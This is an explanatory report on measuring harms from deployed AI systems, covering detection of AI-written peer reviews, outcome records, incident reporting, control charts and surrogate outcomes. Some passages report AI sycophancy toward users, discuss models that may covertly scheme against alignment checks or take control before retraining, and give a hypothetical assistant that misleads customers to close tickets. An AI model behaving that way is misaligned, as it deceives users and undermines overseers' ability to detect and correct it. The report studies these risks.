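In real reviews from the first conferences after ChatGPT's release, the method estimated that AI had substantially modified 6.5% of sentences at CoRL, 9.1% at NeurIPS, 10.6% at ICLR and 16.9% at EMNLP. Reviews for the *Nature* journals showed no significant rise. Using ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar barely changed the estimate, but using it to expand an outline into a full review raised it. The figures therefore include reviews in which AI wrote up a person's points, so they don't show how many reviewers left the judgement to AI.

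Liang and colleagues also derived a limit on the error, which shrinks with 1/√n, as in the formula for comparing outcomes. The error is larger when human and AI text are more alike, but more text can make up for that. However, this result assumes that P and Q are known exactly. The test with no AI text shows why this assumption matters. The estimate of 1.6% had a margin of error of only 0.1 points, and more reviews would have narrowed that margin without bringing the estimate closer to the correct value of zero.

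Choices about the reference text can matter more than sample size. The ICLR estimate was 9.1% with adverbs instead of adjectives, 13.5% with verbs, and 16.3% with reference reviews from an older AI model, GPT-3.5. Each estimate is far above the one the same version of the method gave for the year before ChatGPT, so the rise is well supported, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Later estimates

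More recent work finds much more AI-written text, but its estimates vary more. The table shows estimates of AI-written text in ICLR reviews by conference year. The first column gives the share of sentences, and the others give the share of reviews that a detector flagged. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained their own detector on reviews from 2021, and Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used two existing detectors, MELD and GigaCheck.

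| ICLR year | Liang and colleagues (sentences) | Shen and Wang | Gusev, MELD | Gusev, GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 10.6% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | – | 20.0% | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | – | – | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| 2027 | – | – | 62.7% | 16.8% |

Up to 2025, the detectors gave similar results. After that, the share MELD flagged more than tripled, while GigaCheck's barely changed. Part of the gap arises because MELD flags 39.5% of human reviews that an AI model has only polished, compared with 7.7% for GigaCheck. New AI models may also contribute. Detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained only on a company's earlier models usually still worked on its next one, but not always. In the worst case, detection fell from over 99% of rewrites by one model to 3.8% of those by its successor. A steady share can therefore mean that AI use has levelled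 off or that the detector no longer detects it.

If the rate of false flags is known and stable, an analyst can subtract the expected number of false flags from a total, but that correction doesn't help a conference that acts on individual flags. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) points out that even a low false-positive rate could lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference.

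Researchers can also estimate AI use without AI reference texts. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses data from 2018 to 2022 to project how often certain words would have appeared without AI. The projection for "these" was 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but the word appeared in 50%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, at least 25% of abstracts would have to be AI-assisted to produce this rise (17 points out of a possible 67). The paper then counts abstracts that contain at least one word from a larger set. Nearly every AI-assisted text should contain one of these words, so the minimum is close to the actual share. The paper estimates that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers that month showed signs of AI assistance.

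An earlier study of marker words, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated that at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024 were LLM-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 31% for the same year, in a somewhat different collection of papers. They attribute the difference to the older method, which gives only a lower bound. They also note that two studies using AI reference texts estimated 18% and 35% for the same computer-science abstracts.

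This method depends on projecting human word use, which becomes less certain every year because people may pick up words from AI models or start to avoid them. The models change as well. According to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), use of the word "delve" peaked in 2024 and declined sharply in 2025. A fixed list of marker words would therefore miss more and more AI text.

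The choice of words can also inflate the result, for the same reason that testing many subgroups produces false alarms. Holzwarth and colleagues try several sets of words and keep the one with the highest estimate. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) repeated the procedure on Korean data, but chose the set on one half of the data and measured on the other. This gave an estimate of 72.1% for 2026, compared with 81.1% when the same half was used for both steps. An organisation that searches its outcome data for the worst-looking subgroup can guard against this inflation by measuring the size of the harm on data not used in the search.

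Pooling reviews can reveal small losses in the criticism they provide, as well as the share of AI text, which is not a harm in itself. Gusev used an AI model to list the problems raised in each ICLR review and match them across the reviews of a paper. In 2026, a third review added an average of 6.12 problems that the first two had not raised, compared with 5.46 in 2027. An author would not notice a difference of 0.66 problems, but the averages cover tens of thousands of papers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause is less clear. Reviews that MELD flagged overlapped more than others, but overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, and ICLR changed its review form that year.

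## Where outcome data come from and what they leave out

The formula for comparing outcomes assumes that an organisation knows how every request ended. In practice, the organisation has to work this out from records often kept for other purposes. These records omit some people and some harms, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't add the missing ones.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) catalogued such gaps for NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the comments and excerpts into six kinds of monitoring: functionality (whether the system works as intended), operations (whether the service stays up), human factors (how people interact with it), security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The catalogue lists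 what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often each problem occurs. It also covers only AI systems and the components they directly interact with, not broad societal indicators, so a nationwide rise in petrol margins would probably fall outside it.

### Later events in the same system

The easiest outcome data to collect are later events in the system where the AI works, such as a customer reopening a support ticket or a programmer reverting a change that an AI agent wrote. The organisation already stores these events, often with an identifier that links them to the original output. It can therefore calculate the share of all AI-written changes that programmers revert within 30 days, rather than estimate it from a sample.

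Outcome data miss many failures. A customer may phone instead of reopening the ticket, and a programmer may fix a bug by writing new code instead of reverting the faulty change. A change with an undiscovered bug looks the same in the log as one that works. The log also leaves out people outside the system, such as someone whose personal data a bug exposed. The rate of recorded failures can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. If the support team stops letting customers reopen tickets, the share of reopened tickets falls to zero.

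### User feedback

Companies also collect ratings, survey answers and complaints from users, but most users give none. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automated pop-up surveys or to answer only when unhappy, which would make a service look worse than it is.

Feedback can also make a service look better than it is, because people may like a reply that harms them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the potential to lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A company that used thumbs-up ratings as its outcome measure would count these conversations as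 successes and miss any later regret, since users give the rating on the spot.

The people who give feedback can also change. In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models could explain the increase, but so could a change in who leaves feedback, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

### Administrative records

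Hospitals, banks and government offices record events such as deaths, missed loan payments and price changes. The AI company doesn't control these records, and they include people who never complain. But they usually don't record whether AI was involved. The German petrol price data, for example, didn't show which stations used pricing software.

Most electronic health records do not consistently flag which diagnoses and treatment recommendations AI informed, according to *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026). They also cover only people who reach a hospital or clinic. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone they don't need a doctor, the mistake enters a health record only if that person seeks care later, and the record probably won't mention the chatbot.

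### Incident reports

An incident report describes a harmful event that somebody has already connected to an AI system. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and an OECD monitor collects news headlines from around the world. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that most entries are news events, such as the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. Such an entry shows that a system was misused or went wrong, but not how it usually behaves.

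Low-stakes harms are unlikely to make the news. Rao and colleagues cite a question from another paper: how could an incident system capture a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may not be observable in any one of them? Few people would file an incident report about a wrong answer that costs a customer €2, even if the same error happened 65,000 times a month.

Companies know about many more failures than they publish. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) says that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) warns that New York's new reporting law gives some of those companies a reason to avoid reporting. It adds that developers struggle to observe incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

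### Surveys and field studies

Researchers can also ask people about their lives or watch them at work. They can then choose the outcome in advance and measure things that logs don't record, such as the loneliness scores in the four-week ChatGPT trial. But they miss people who decline to take part or drop out, as well as effects that appear after the study ends. Studies are also slow to start. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that approval can take months even for studies exempt from full ethics review.

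Many studies record the outcome but not the outputs that led to it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which reports a randomised trial, notes that trials of conversational agents have rarely examined the conversations. The first such trial of a generative therapy chatbot reported changes in symptoms. Its researchers monitored the conversations for safety but did not analyse them systematically. If patients in such a trial got worse, nobody would know which replies to change.

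### The denominator problem

Even a complete list of harms is hard to interpret if nobody knows how often people used the system. Santoro, who advises a project that classifies AI incidents, calls this the denominator problem. A rate is the number of harms (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities for harm (the denominator), and for most uses of AI only a rough numerator exists. The number of reports is

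reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people use a system 10 million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and victims report 10% of the harms. That gives 100 reports. The number would double to 200 the next year if the system got worse and caused harm in two uses in 10,000. It would also double if the system stayed the same but people used it 20 million times, or if victims reported 20% of the harms.

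Santoro cites self-driving cars as a field where harm can be measured against use, because regulators can calculate crashes per mile. No one records how many deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) are made, and there is no agreed unit for counting them. The unit could be files created, people who see them, or situations in which they could do damage. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, but no one knows how many individual decisions AI shapes.

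An analyst who knows the number of uses can rule out growth in use as the explanation for the extra reports, but still can't tell whether they come from more failures or better reporting. Cars are an easier case partly because companies must report crashes, which keeps the share of crashes that are reported high and fairly stable.

In healthcare, the choice of denominator also changes the result. Santoro describes three options. The table applies each one to a hypothetical hospital with 20 harmful events in a month.

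| What counts as one use | Number in the month | Harmful events per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of the AI system, whether or not a clinician sees it | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| Every recommendation that a clinician responds to | 40,000 | 50 |
| Every patient encounter in which AI is active | 10,000 | 200 |

If the supplier doubled the number of risk scores that the software calculates in the background, the rate per output would halve without making any patient safer. The rate per encounter is easier to estimate, but it treats a trivial use of AI like one that decided the treatment. The rate per AI-informed decision is closest to the moment when AI affects care, and hospitals could calculate it if their records flagged those decisions. Santoro also wants each rate split by characteristics such as race, gender and insurance status. He adds that even a well-measured rate can't show whether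 AI caused the harm.

Regulators and the public have the most trouble finding out the total number of requests an AI system handled. A company that runs its own support assistant knows that total, so its main difficulty is counting how many requests led to a given outcome.

### Split and missing records

Often no single company holds both the outputs and the outcomes. One company develops a model, and another (the deployer) builds it into a product. The deployer may see that a customer asked for a refund, while the developer can compare the model's behaviour across thousands of deployers. According to one of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, developers don't know how people use their model unless deployers monitor this and tell them. Privacy law and promises to business customers may prevent deployers from sharing the logs. Employers have a similar problem when staff use AI through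 personal accounts, because the work arrives with no record that AI helped produce it.

The correct answer needed to check an output (the "ground truth") sometimes comes late or never. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. If its AI system wrongly rejects someone, the bank never finds out, because that person gets no loan to repay. The bank can therefore use its data to detect too many bad loans, but to measure wrongful rejections it would have to lend to some applicants whom the system would reject, or find out how they fared with other lenders.

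Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easy to get. An organisation that has good data on reopened tickets but none on customers who gave up may treat reopened tickets as the whole outcome.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a way to collect harms that other records leave out. In their scheme, aggregated individual reporting, people affected by an AI system report bad experiences, and an administrator looks for patterns across the reports. It works in four steps:

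1. The administrator chooses the system to evaluate and the people who may report. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.
2. People report specific experiences. Depending on the harm, the form may ask for a chat transcript, a written description or only the person's demographic group.
3. The administrator pools the reports as they arrive and analyses them, for example with a repeated statistical test or by grouping similar descriptions.
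4. If the pooled reports meet a chosen condition, the administrator acts. A developer can withdraw a new version, a hospital can change its rules for using the product, and an outsider can publish the evidence or go to court.

The US system for reporting vaccine side effects already monitors aggregate outcomes alongside individual cases. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, so investigators look for side effects that people report more often than expected from baseline rates. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients. Later analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the raised risk appeared to be limited to younger men.

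By contrast, the US consumer-finance regulator passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from analysing these complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them. The comparison shows that an organisation can collect thousands of reports without using them to find patterns. It doesn't prove that pooling reports explains the agencies' different results, because the two agencies differ in other ways too.

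Social media sometimes serves the same purpose informally. After an April 2025 update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, so many people posted examples that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think this worked partly because the fault affected almost everyone and the examples were entertaining. Around the same time, Reddit users described people who had developed delusions over weeks of using ChatGPT. OpenAI took no comparably decisive public action on that problem, though it was also harder to fix than a single faulty update.

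The main weakness of the scheme is that people differ in how readily they report. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but files 30% of the reports of discrimination. Per applicant, its members report about 3.9 times as often as everyone else. They may face more discrimination, or they may be more willing to report it. If the administrator can assume that the reports are genuine and that members are at most twice as likely as other applicants to report the same treatment, discrimination must be at least 1.9 times as common in that group. One method Dai and colleagues discuss relies on this kind of assumption.

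The scheme also misses harm to people who don't notice it or don't know that AI was involved. A developer that runs the scheme can ignore the results or keep them private. Dai and colleagues found no public scheme of this type in mainstream use for AI, so its value there is largely untested. It seems best suited to finding harms that nobody thought to measure, which an organisation can then count in other data.

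### Prevalence estimates from conversations

AI companies can search their users' conversations without waiting for anyone to report a problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress or dependence.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
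| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

Because these signs are so rare, small classifier errors can greatly distort the estimated share of users who show them. Suppose 500 of every million users show a sign. A classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 400 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The estimated share would be 0.14%, while the true share is 0.05%. A better classifier could halve the false flags, and the estimate would fall to 0.09% even if the users had not changed. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

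Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model removed irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming their belief that the government is plotting against them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment.

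More recently, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and selected those in which people asked for personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes the company as reporting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in 9% of these conversations. The share was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The 9% can't be compared with the 0.076%, because it covers a milder fault and is a share of only the conversations that sought guidance. Anthropic also reports that the sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half as high for Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6.

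These figures are aggregate statistics about ChatGPT's replies or users' messages, not about outcomes. A message that suggests suicidal intent shows how someone may have felt when they wrote it, but not whether ChatGPT made things better or worse, or whether the person got help. OpenAI's estimate that an update cut undesirable replies by 65–80% measures replies against the company's own guidelines, not their effect on users, and clinicians who judged such replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. To measure outcomes, OpenAI would have to follow users after the conversation, for instance through surveys or health records, which would raise serious privacy problems.

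Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring outcomes by looking for signs that harm had already happened, such as users regretting that they had sent a message Claude wrote for them. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to say so. But the figures are a lower bound only if the classifier makes few false flags. Over 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is a loose standard for such rare events.

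### When nobody can safely wait for the outcome

For some work, outcome data would arrive too late to be useful. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses plans to have AI agents do alignment research on more capable successors. The research is meant to produce an estimate, called a safety assessment, of how likely the next model is not to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The direct way to check the assessment would be to deploy the model where it could do serious harm and see what it does. If the assessment is too optimistic, the model could do catastrophic damage before anyone corrects the mistake. In Christiano's low-stakes setting, by contrast, developers have time to correct mistakes.

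When researchers lack outcome data, they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with deliberately built-in flaws, and measurements of a model's internal states. They then have to judge what the results imply about a more capable model in real use, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically bad at such judgments. Reviewing individual outputs doesn't solve this, because training agents to win human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

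Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the model passes all three only 0.1% of the time. If all three tests depend on the same mistaken assumption, the model could pass them all 10% of the time. An assessment that treats the tests as independent would then understate the risk a hundredfold, even if every test report were accurate. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to share more errors than human researchers do, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model.

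Much of this argument is a prediction, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch. People can also safely observe some results in alignment research, such as whether the code for an experiment runs. An organisation can monitor those results, but a high share of working code is weak evidence that the final safety assessment is right. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward. Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, though nobody can directly test whether it has. Or they could break hard judgments into parts that are easier to check, but someone would still have to combine the parts without knowing how far their errors overlap.

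## Alarms over time and the cost of delay

Testing outcomes every week adds false alarms, just as testing many subgroups does. At the 5% level, a year of separate weekly tests has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Because each test uses only one week's data, it can also miss a fault that adds a few bad outcomes every week without making any single week look unusual. A control chart reduces both problems by carrying evidence over from one week to the next.

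### How a control chart works

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the results exceed an allowance:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of bad outcomes in week t, k is the allowance, and Sₜ is the running total, which starts at zero. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, h.

Suppose 20 customers a week normally complain about a wrong refund, and the company wants to detect a rise to 26. It sets the allowance at 23, halfway between the two, and the limit at 12. A fault begins in week 4.

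| Week | Complaints | Complaints minus 23 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 27 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 24 | +1 | 5 |
| 6 | 28 | +5 | 10 |
| 7 | 26 | +3 | 13 (alarm) |

Weekly counts that average 20 have a standard deviation of about 4.5. An alarm that required a single week's count to be three standard deviations above the average would need 34 complaints, so it would have missed this fault. Resetting the running total to zero in weeks 1 and 3 also matters, because a run of good weeks would otherwise push the total below zero and delay the alarm for a later fault.

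The best allowance for detecting a rise of a given size is the baseline plus half that rise, according to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university slides. A smaller allowance suits smaller faults but makes the chart slower to react to large ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the theory, reports that CUSUM is exactly optimal by one standard measure, the average delay after the least favourable run of earlier results. The review describes that measure as pessimistic. The optimality result also assumes that the analyst knows how outcomes vary before and after the fault, which is rarely true of a new AI system.

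### Choosing the limit

A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table shows this trade-off for a fault that raises the weekly result by one standard deviation. The limit is in standard deviations, the allowance is half a standard deviation, and the chart detects only rises. The figures come from a standard approximation.

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the fault |
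|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 weeks (2 years) | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 338 weeks (6½ years) | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 938 weeks (18 years) | 10 weeks |
| 6 | 2,573 weeks (49 years) | 12 weeks |

Each step up in the limit adds two weeks to the detection delay and makes false alarms almost three times as rare. For a single chart, that is usually worthwhile. But a company that runs 1,000 charts, such as one for each combination of product and language, would still get about one false alarm a week with a limit of 5.

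The company can also start the running total above zero. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, calculates that a chart with a limit of 5 detects this fault after 10.4 observations on average and gives a false alarm every 465. That is about twice the false-alarm rate in the table, as expected for a chart that detects falls as well as rises. Starting the total at half the limit reduces the detection time to 6.4 observations and makes false alarms slightly more frequent, at one every 430. This head start is useful for a new AI model, which may have a fault from its first day, but it doesn't help with faults that develop later.

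### Bristol and Shipman

In two British medical cases, investigators later established what had gone wrong, so statisticians could check when a chart would have raised an alarm. Raw death counts would be misleading because some doctors treat sicker patients. A risk-adjusted chart therefore scores each patient's outcome according to their predicted risk of death, p. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the total and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p). For a patient with a 2% risk, a death adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a 50% risk, a death adds only 0.29 and a survival subtracts 0.41.

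*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a close relative of CUSUM to old records. One set covered babies under one who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. Another covered older patients (65 and over) of Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner (GP) who murdered more than 200 people. The paper also tested a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant deviation from expected performance.

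For Bristol, the method could have raised an alarm once the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register came out. This suggests that the delay was partly due to the lack of a baseline, since a hospital can't tell that its death rate is too high until it knows what rate to expect. For Shipman, the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors he was compared with.

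Shipman committed most of the murders in those twelve years. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a patient he killed in January 1986 was the 65th of 260 victims the official inquiry considered confirmed or probable. An alarm at the end of 1985 would therefore have come before 196 of the deaths, and 13 years before his arrest. But the paper stresses that such an alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual GPs' patients.

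Usable data began in 1993. A chart based on those data would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, according to a witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the deaths of babies in hospital. The statement adds that the signal alone would not have shown that he was a murderer.

### Doctors who had done nothing wrong

A chart sensitive enough to detect Shipman also flags other doctors. *Following Shipman* (2003), a pilot study by Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London, ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 GPs in five English health authorities, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. When the alarm was set to detect a two-standard-deviation rise in mortality, 33 GPs, including Shipman, crossed the limit.

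A stricter setting, designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations, flagged Shipman and 11 others. If these rates held for the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales, the first setting would flag about 860 doctors besides Shipman, and the stricter one about 295.

The underlying problem was that the researchers knew little about the patients. Even after they adjusted for age, annual death rates differed more than 30-fold between GPs. They estimated how much of this variation came from unmeasured differences between patients and allowed for it when they set the alarms, but doctors with many very frail patients still stood out.

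Five of the 11 doctors worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined the year of alarm for each of these five. Their patients had died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the local rate for people of the same age and sex. More than a third of the deaths were in nursing homes, and the doctors with the highest share of such deaths also had the highest death rates. Billett and colleagues concluded that the rates were probably high just because the doctors had many patients in nursing homes.

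They also had two experienced GPs review the records of 153 patients who had died. The reviewers found no evidence of poor care, and in 114 cases at least one of them would have signed the death certificate. In the other 39, the notes contained too little information for either to be sure. The reviewers knew why they were reading the files, which may have influenced them. Billett and colleagues also warn that the nursing-home explanation isn't fully reassuring, since care in a home can be poor and nobody knew how many deaths to expect there. The investigation covered one year for each of five doctors and took a lot of time and money.

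Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that such charts are feasible with good data, but only as a screening tool that shows where to investigate. A support team flagged for bad outcomes may similarly have the hardest customers, and an AI system that handles only disputed bills will look worse than one that answers questions about opening hours. An organisation has to record how difficult each request was before it compares teams or systems.

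### The four parts of lag

The chart's delay in detecting a rise in harm is only part of the lag. The harm first has to appear and someone has to record it, and after the alarm someone has to find the cause and act.

Suppose a fault in a support assistant harms 1,000 customers a month:

- A wrong fee appears on the customer's statement after one month.
- The complaint reaches the database two weeks later.
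- The chart takes six weeks to raise an alarm.
- Engineers need another month to find the fault and remove it.

The parts add up to four months, so the fault harms 4,000 customers before it is repaired. At that point the database contains at most 2,500 of them, because the cases from the last six weeks have not arrived yet. Complaints will continue at the old rate for six more weeks, and the company could wrongly conclude that the repair failed.

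In a large service, the chart may well be the fastest part of the process. Suppose an assistant handles 1.3 million requests a month, and 2% normally end badly. A fault that raises this rate by 0.1 percentage points adds about 43 bad outcomes a day to the usual total of roughly 870. If the days are independent and the baseline is steady, a chart with a limit of 5 detects the fault in about six days. If normal fluctuations double the daily variation, detection takes about 17 days. By contrast, the higher petrol margins in Germany took about a year to start appearing, and no chart setting could have shortened that wait.

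The company can detect problems sooner by lowering the limit, but this causes more false alarms. Each week gained through faster records or faster repairs saves as many customers as a week gained in detection, without adding false alarms. Repairs may need the most attention. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST complained that there was no clear plan for what to do after monitoring found an anomaly.

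### Lag in a working system

English hospitals have had a national alarm system since 2007. Imperial College London runs CUSUM charts on deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every acute non-specialist hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). The alarms helped trigger the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

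Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, found that the warning letter came a median of 15 weeks after deaths crossed the limit. The regulator's investigation then took a median of 23 weeks from the letter, and in one case 59 weeks. Together, that is about nine months, not counting the time when deaths were rising towards the limit.

The designers set the limits very high because frequent false alarms would have reduced hospitals' confidence in the system. Each chart has an estimated 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, but the 135 trusts have more than 16,000 charts between them, so chance alone can produce about 16 alarms a year. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) estimates that chance may account for 49 of the 255 alarms (19%) over almost three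 years.

Of 154 alarms that the regulator pursued, 106 (69%) led hospitals to identify care that they could improve, and in 38 (25%) the hospital thought that the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Half involved errors in how staff had coded diagnoses or treatments. But the study has no comparison group, so it can't show how often the same search would have found improvable care in hospitals without an alarm.

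Deaths fell after the alarms, but much of the fall came too early for the letters to explain it. In the three months up to an alarm, the average flagged group had 3.8 deaths a month, compared with 2.0 expected. In the next three months, when most hospitals had not yet received a letter, the average was already down to 2.5. It later settled at around 2.2. Some hospitals may have acted on their own data. Another likely cause, which Cecil and colleagues also mention, is regression to the mean. An alarm is more likely to sound after a run of bad luck, and deaths then tend to fall back towards their usual level whether or not anyone acts.

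A company that withdraws an AI model after an alarm may wrongly conclude that the model was at fault, because the company's numbers will probably improve even if the alarm was false. To guard against this, the company can judge the withdrawal on a group of requests that did not contribute to the alarm.

### A formal bound on the damage

The same delay appears in Christiano's account of low-stakes settings, in which no small number of decisions matters much. His goal for such a setting is that a system which developers keep retraining should fall short of a fully aligned one by a total of at most order

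ρk√T

Here T is the number of decisions, and ρ is the most that any one decision can change the final result if all later decisions are good. The delay k is the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one (it is unrelated to the chart's allowance).

The argument first splits the total shortfall into one loss per decision. Each loss is how much less the actual system achieved at that step than an aligned system would have, again assuming that everything afterwards goes well. These losses add up exactly to the total shortfall, and each is at most ρ, so the worst case is ρT. But if developers keep training the system on its past decisions, the losses should shrink over time. For convex training problems, a well-behaved class, mathematicians have proved that the sum grows only with √T.

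An invented example shows how much the delay matters. It treats each day's work as one decision, assumes that the worst possible day costs €10,000, and ignores the constant that "of order" leaves out. With a delay of 30 days, the bound over 3,600 days (about ten years) is 10,000 × 30 × 60, or €18 million, and doubling the delay would double it. The €18 million is half the worst case and averages €5,000 a day. With the same 30-day delay over four times as many days, the average falls to €2,500 a day.

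On these assumptions, the bound is better than the worst case only when T exceeds k². That takes 900 days with a delay of 30 days, and 14,400 days, or almost 40 years, with a delay of 120 days. An organisation with a four-month delay therefore gets no useful guarantee from the bound, although its actual losses may be far below the worst case. Christiano considered the bound meaningful only if ρk, the damage that systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

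The result also rests on several assumptions, of which the first is the most demanding:

- **A correct objective.** Training has to reward each decision according to its true effect. Christiano accepted that nobody can calculate this exactly. If a company trains its assistant on closed tickets, the bound limits how many tickets stay open, not how much money customers lose.
- **No fast catastrophes.** AI systems must not be able to corrupt their own training or take control from people before developers can retrain them.
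- **Some random variation.** The system has to try different decisions now and then, so that it makes sense to ask what each one would have led to.
- **Learning that works.** Neural networks are not convex, so the proof doesn't cover them. Christiano expected a similar result to hold, but on heuristic grounds.

According to the formula, an organisation can limit the damage by acting on earlier evidence, which reduces k, or by letting each version of the system affect fewer people at first, which reduces ρ.

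### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of a result that takes a long time to appear. A company that cares whether customers leave within a year might look at whether their first request was resolved within a week. The company can then act after a week, if the early measurement predicts whether customers leave.

Economists have a method, the surrogate index, that combines several early measurements into one prediction. It has three steps:

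1. The analyst takes older records that contain both the early measurements and the long-term outcome, and estimates how the first predict the second.
2. The company assigns new customers at random to the old or the new version of its system and collects only the early measurements.
3. The analyst uses the estimated relationship to predict each new customer's long-term outcome, then compares the average prediction for the two versions.

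Suppose that in the older records 12% of customers with an unresolved request left within a year, compared with 4% of the rest. The old version leaves 10% of requests unresolved, so we would predict that 4.8% of customers will leave within a year. The new version leaves 7% unresolved, so the prediction falls to 4.56%. This estimated improvement of about a quarter of a percentage point is available a year before anyone could confirm it.

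The method requires the early measurements to capture every way the new version affects the long-term outcome. This means that once the analyst knows a customer's early measurements, knowing which version served that customer must not improve the prediction of that outcome. The relationship between early measurements and long-term outcomes in the older records must also still hold for the new customers.

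The first condition fails if the new version resolves more requests by confidently telling customers that a wrong fee is correct. They accept the answer and the ticket closes, but some discover the error later and leave. If this raises the share of "resolved" customers who leave from 4% to 5%, the true figure for the new version is 5.5%, which is worse than the old version's, and a company relying on the index would have chosen the wrong version. Thumbs-up ratings of Claude conversations have the same weakness when used as a surrogate.

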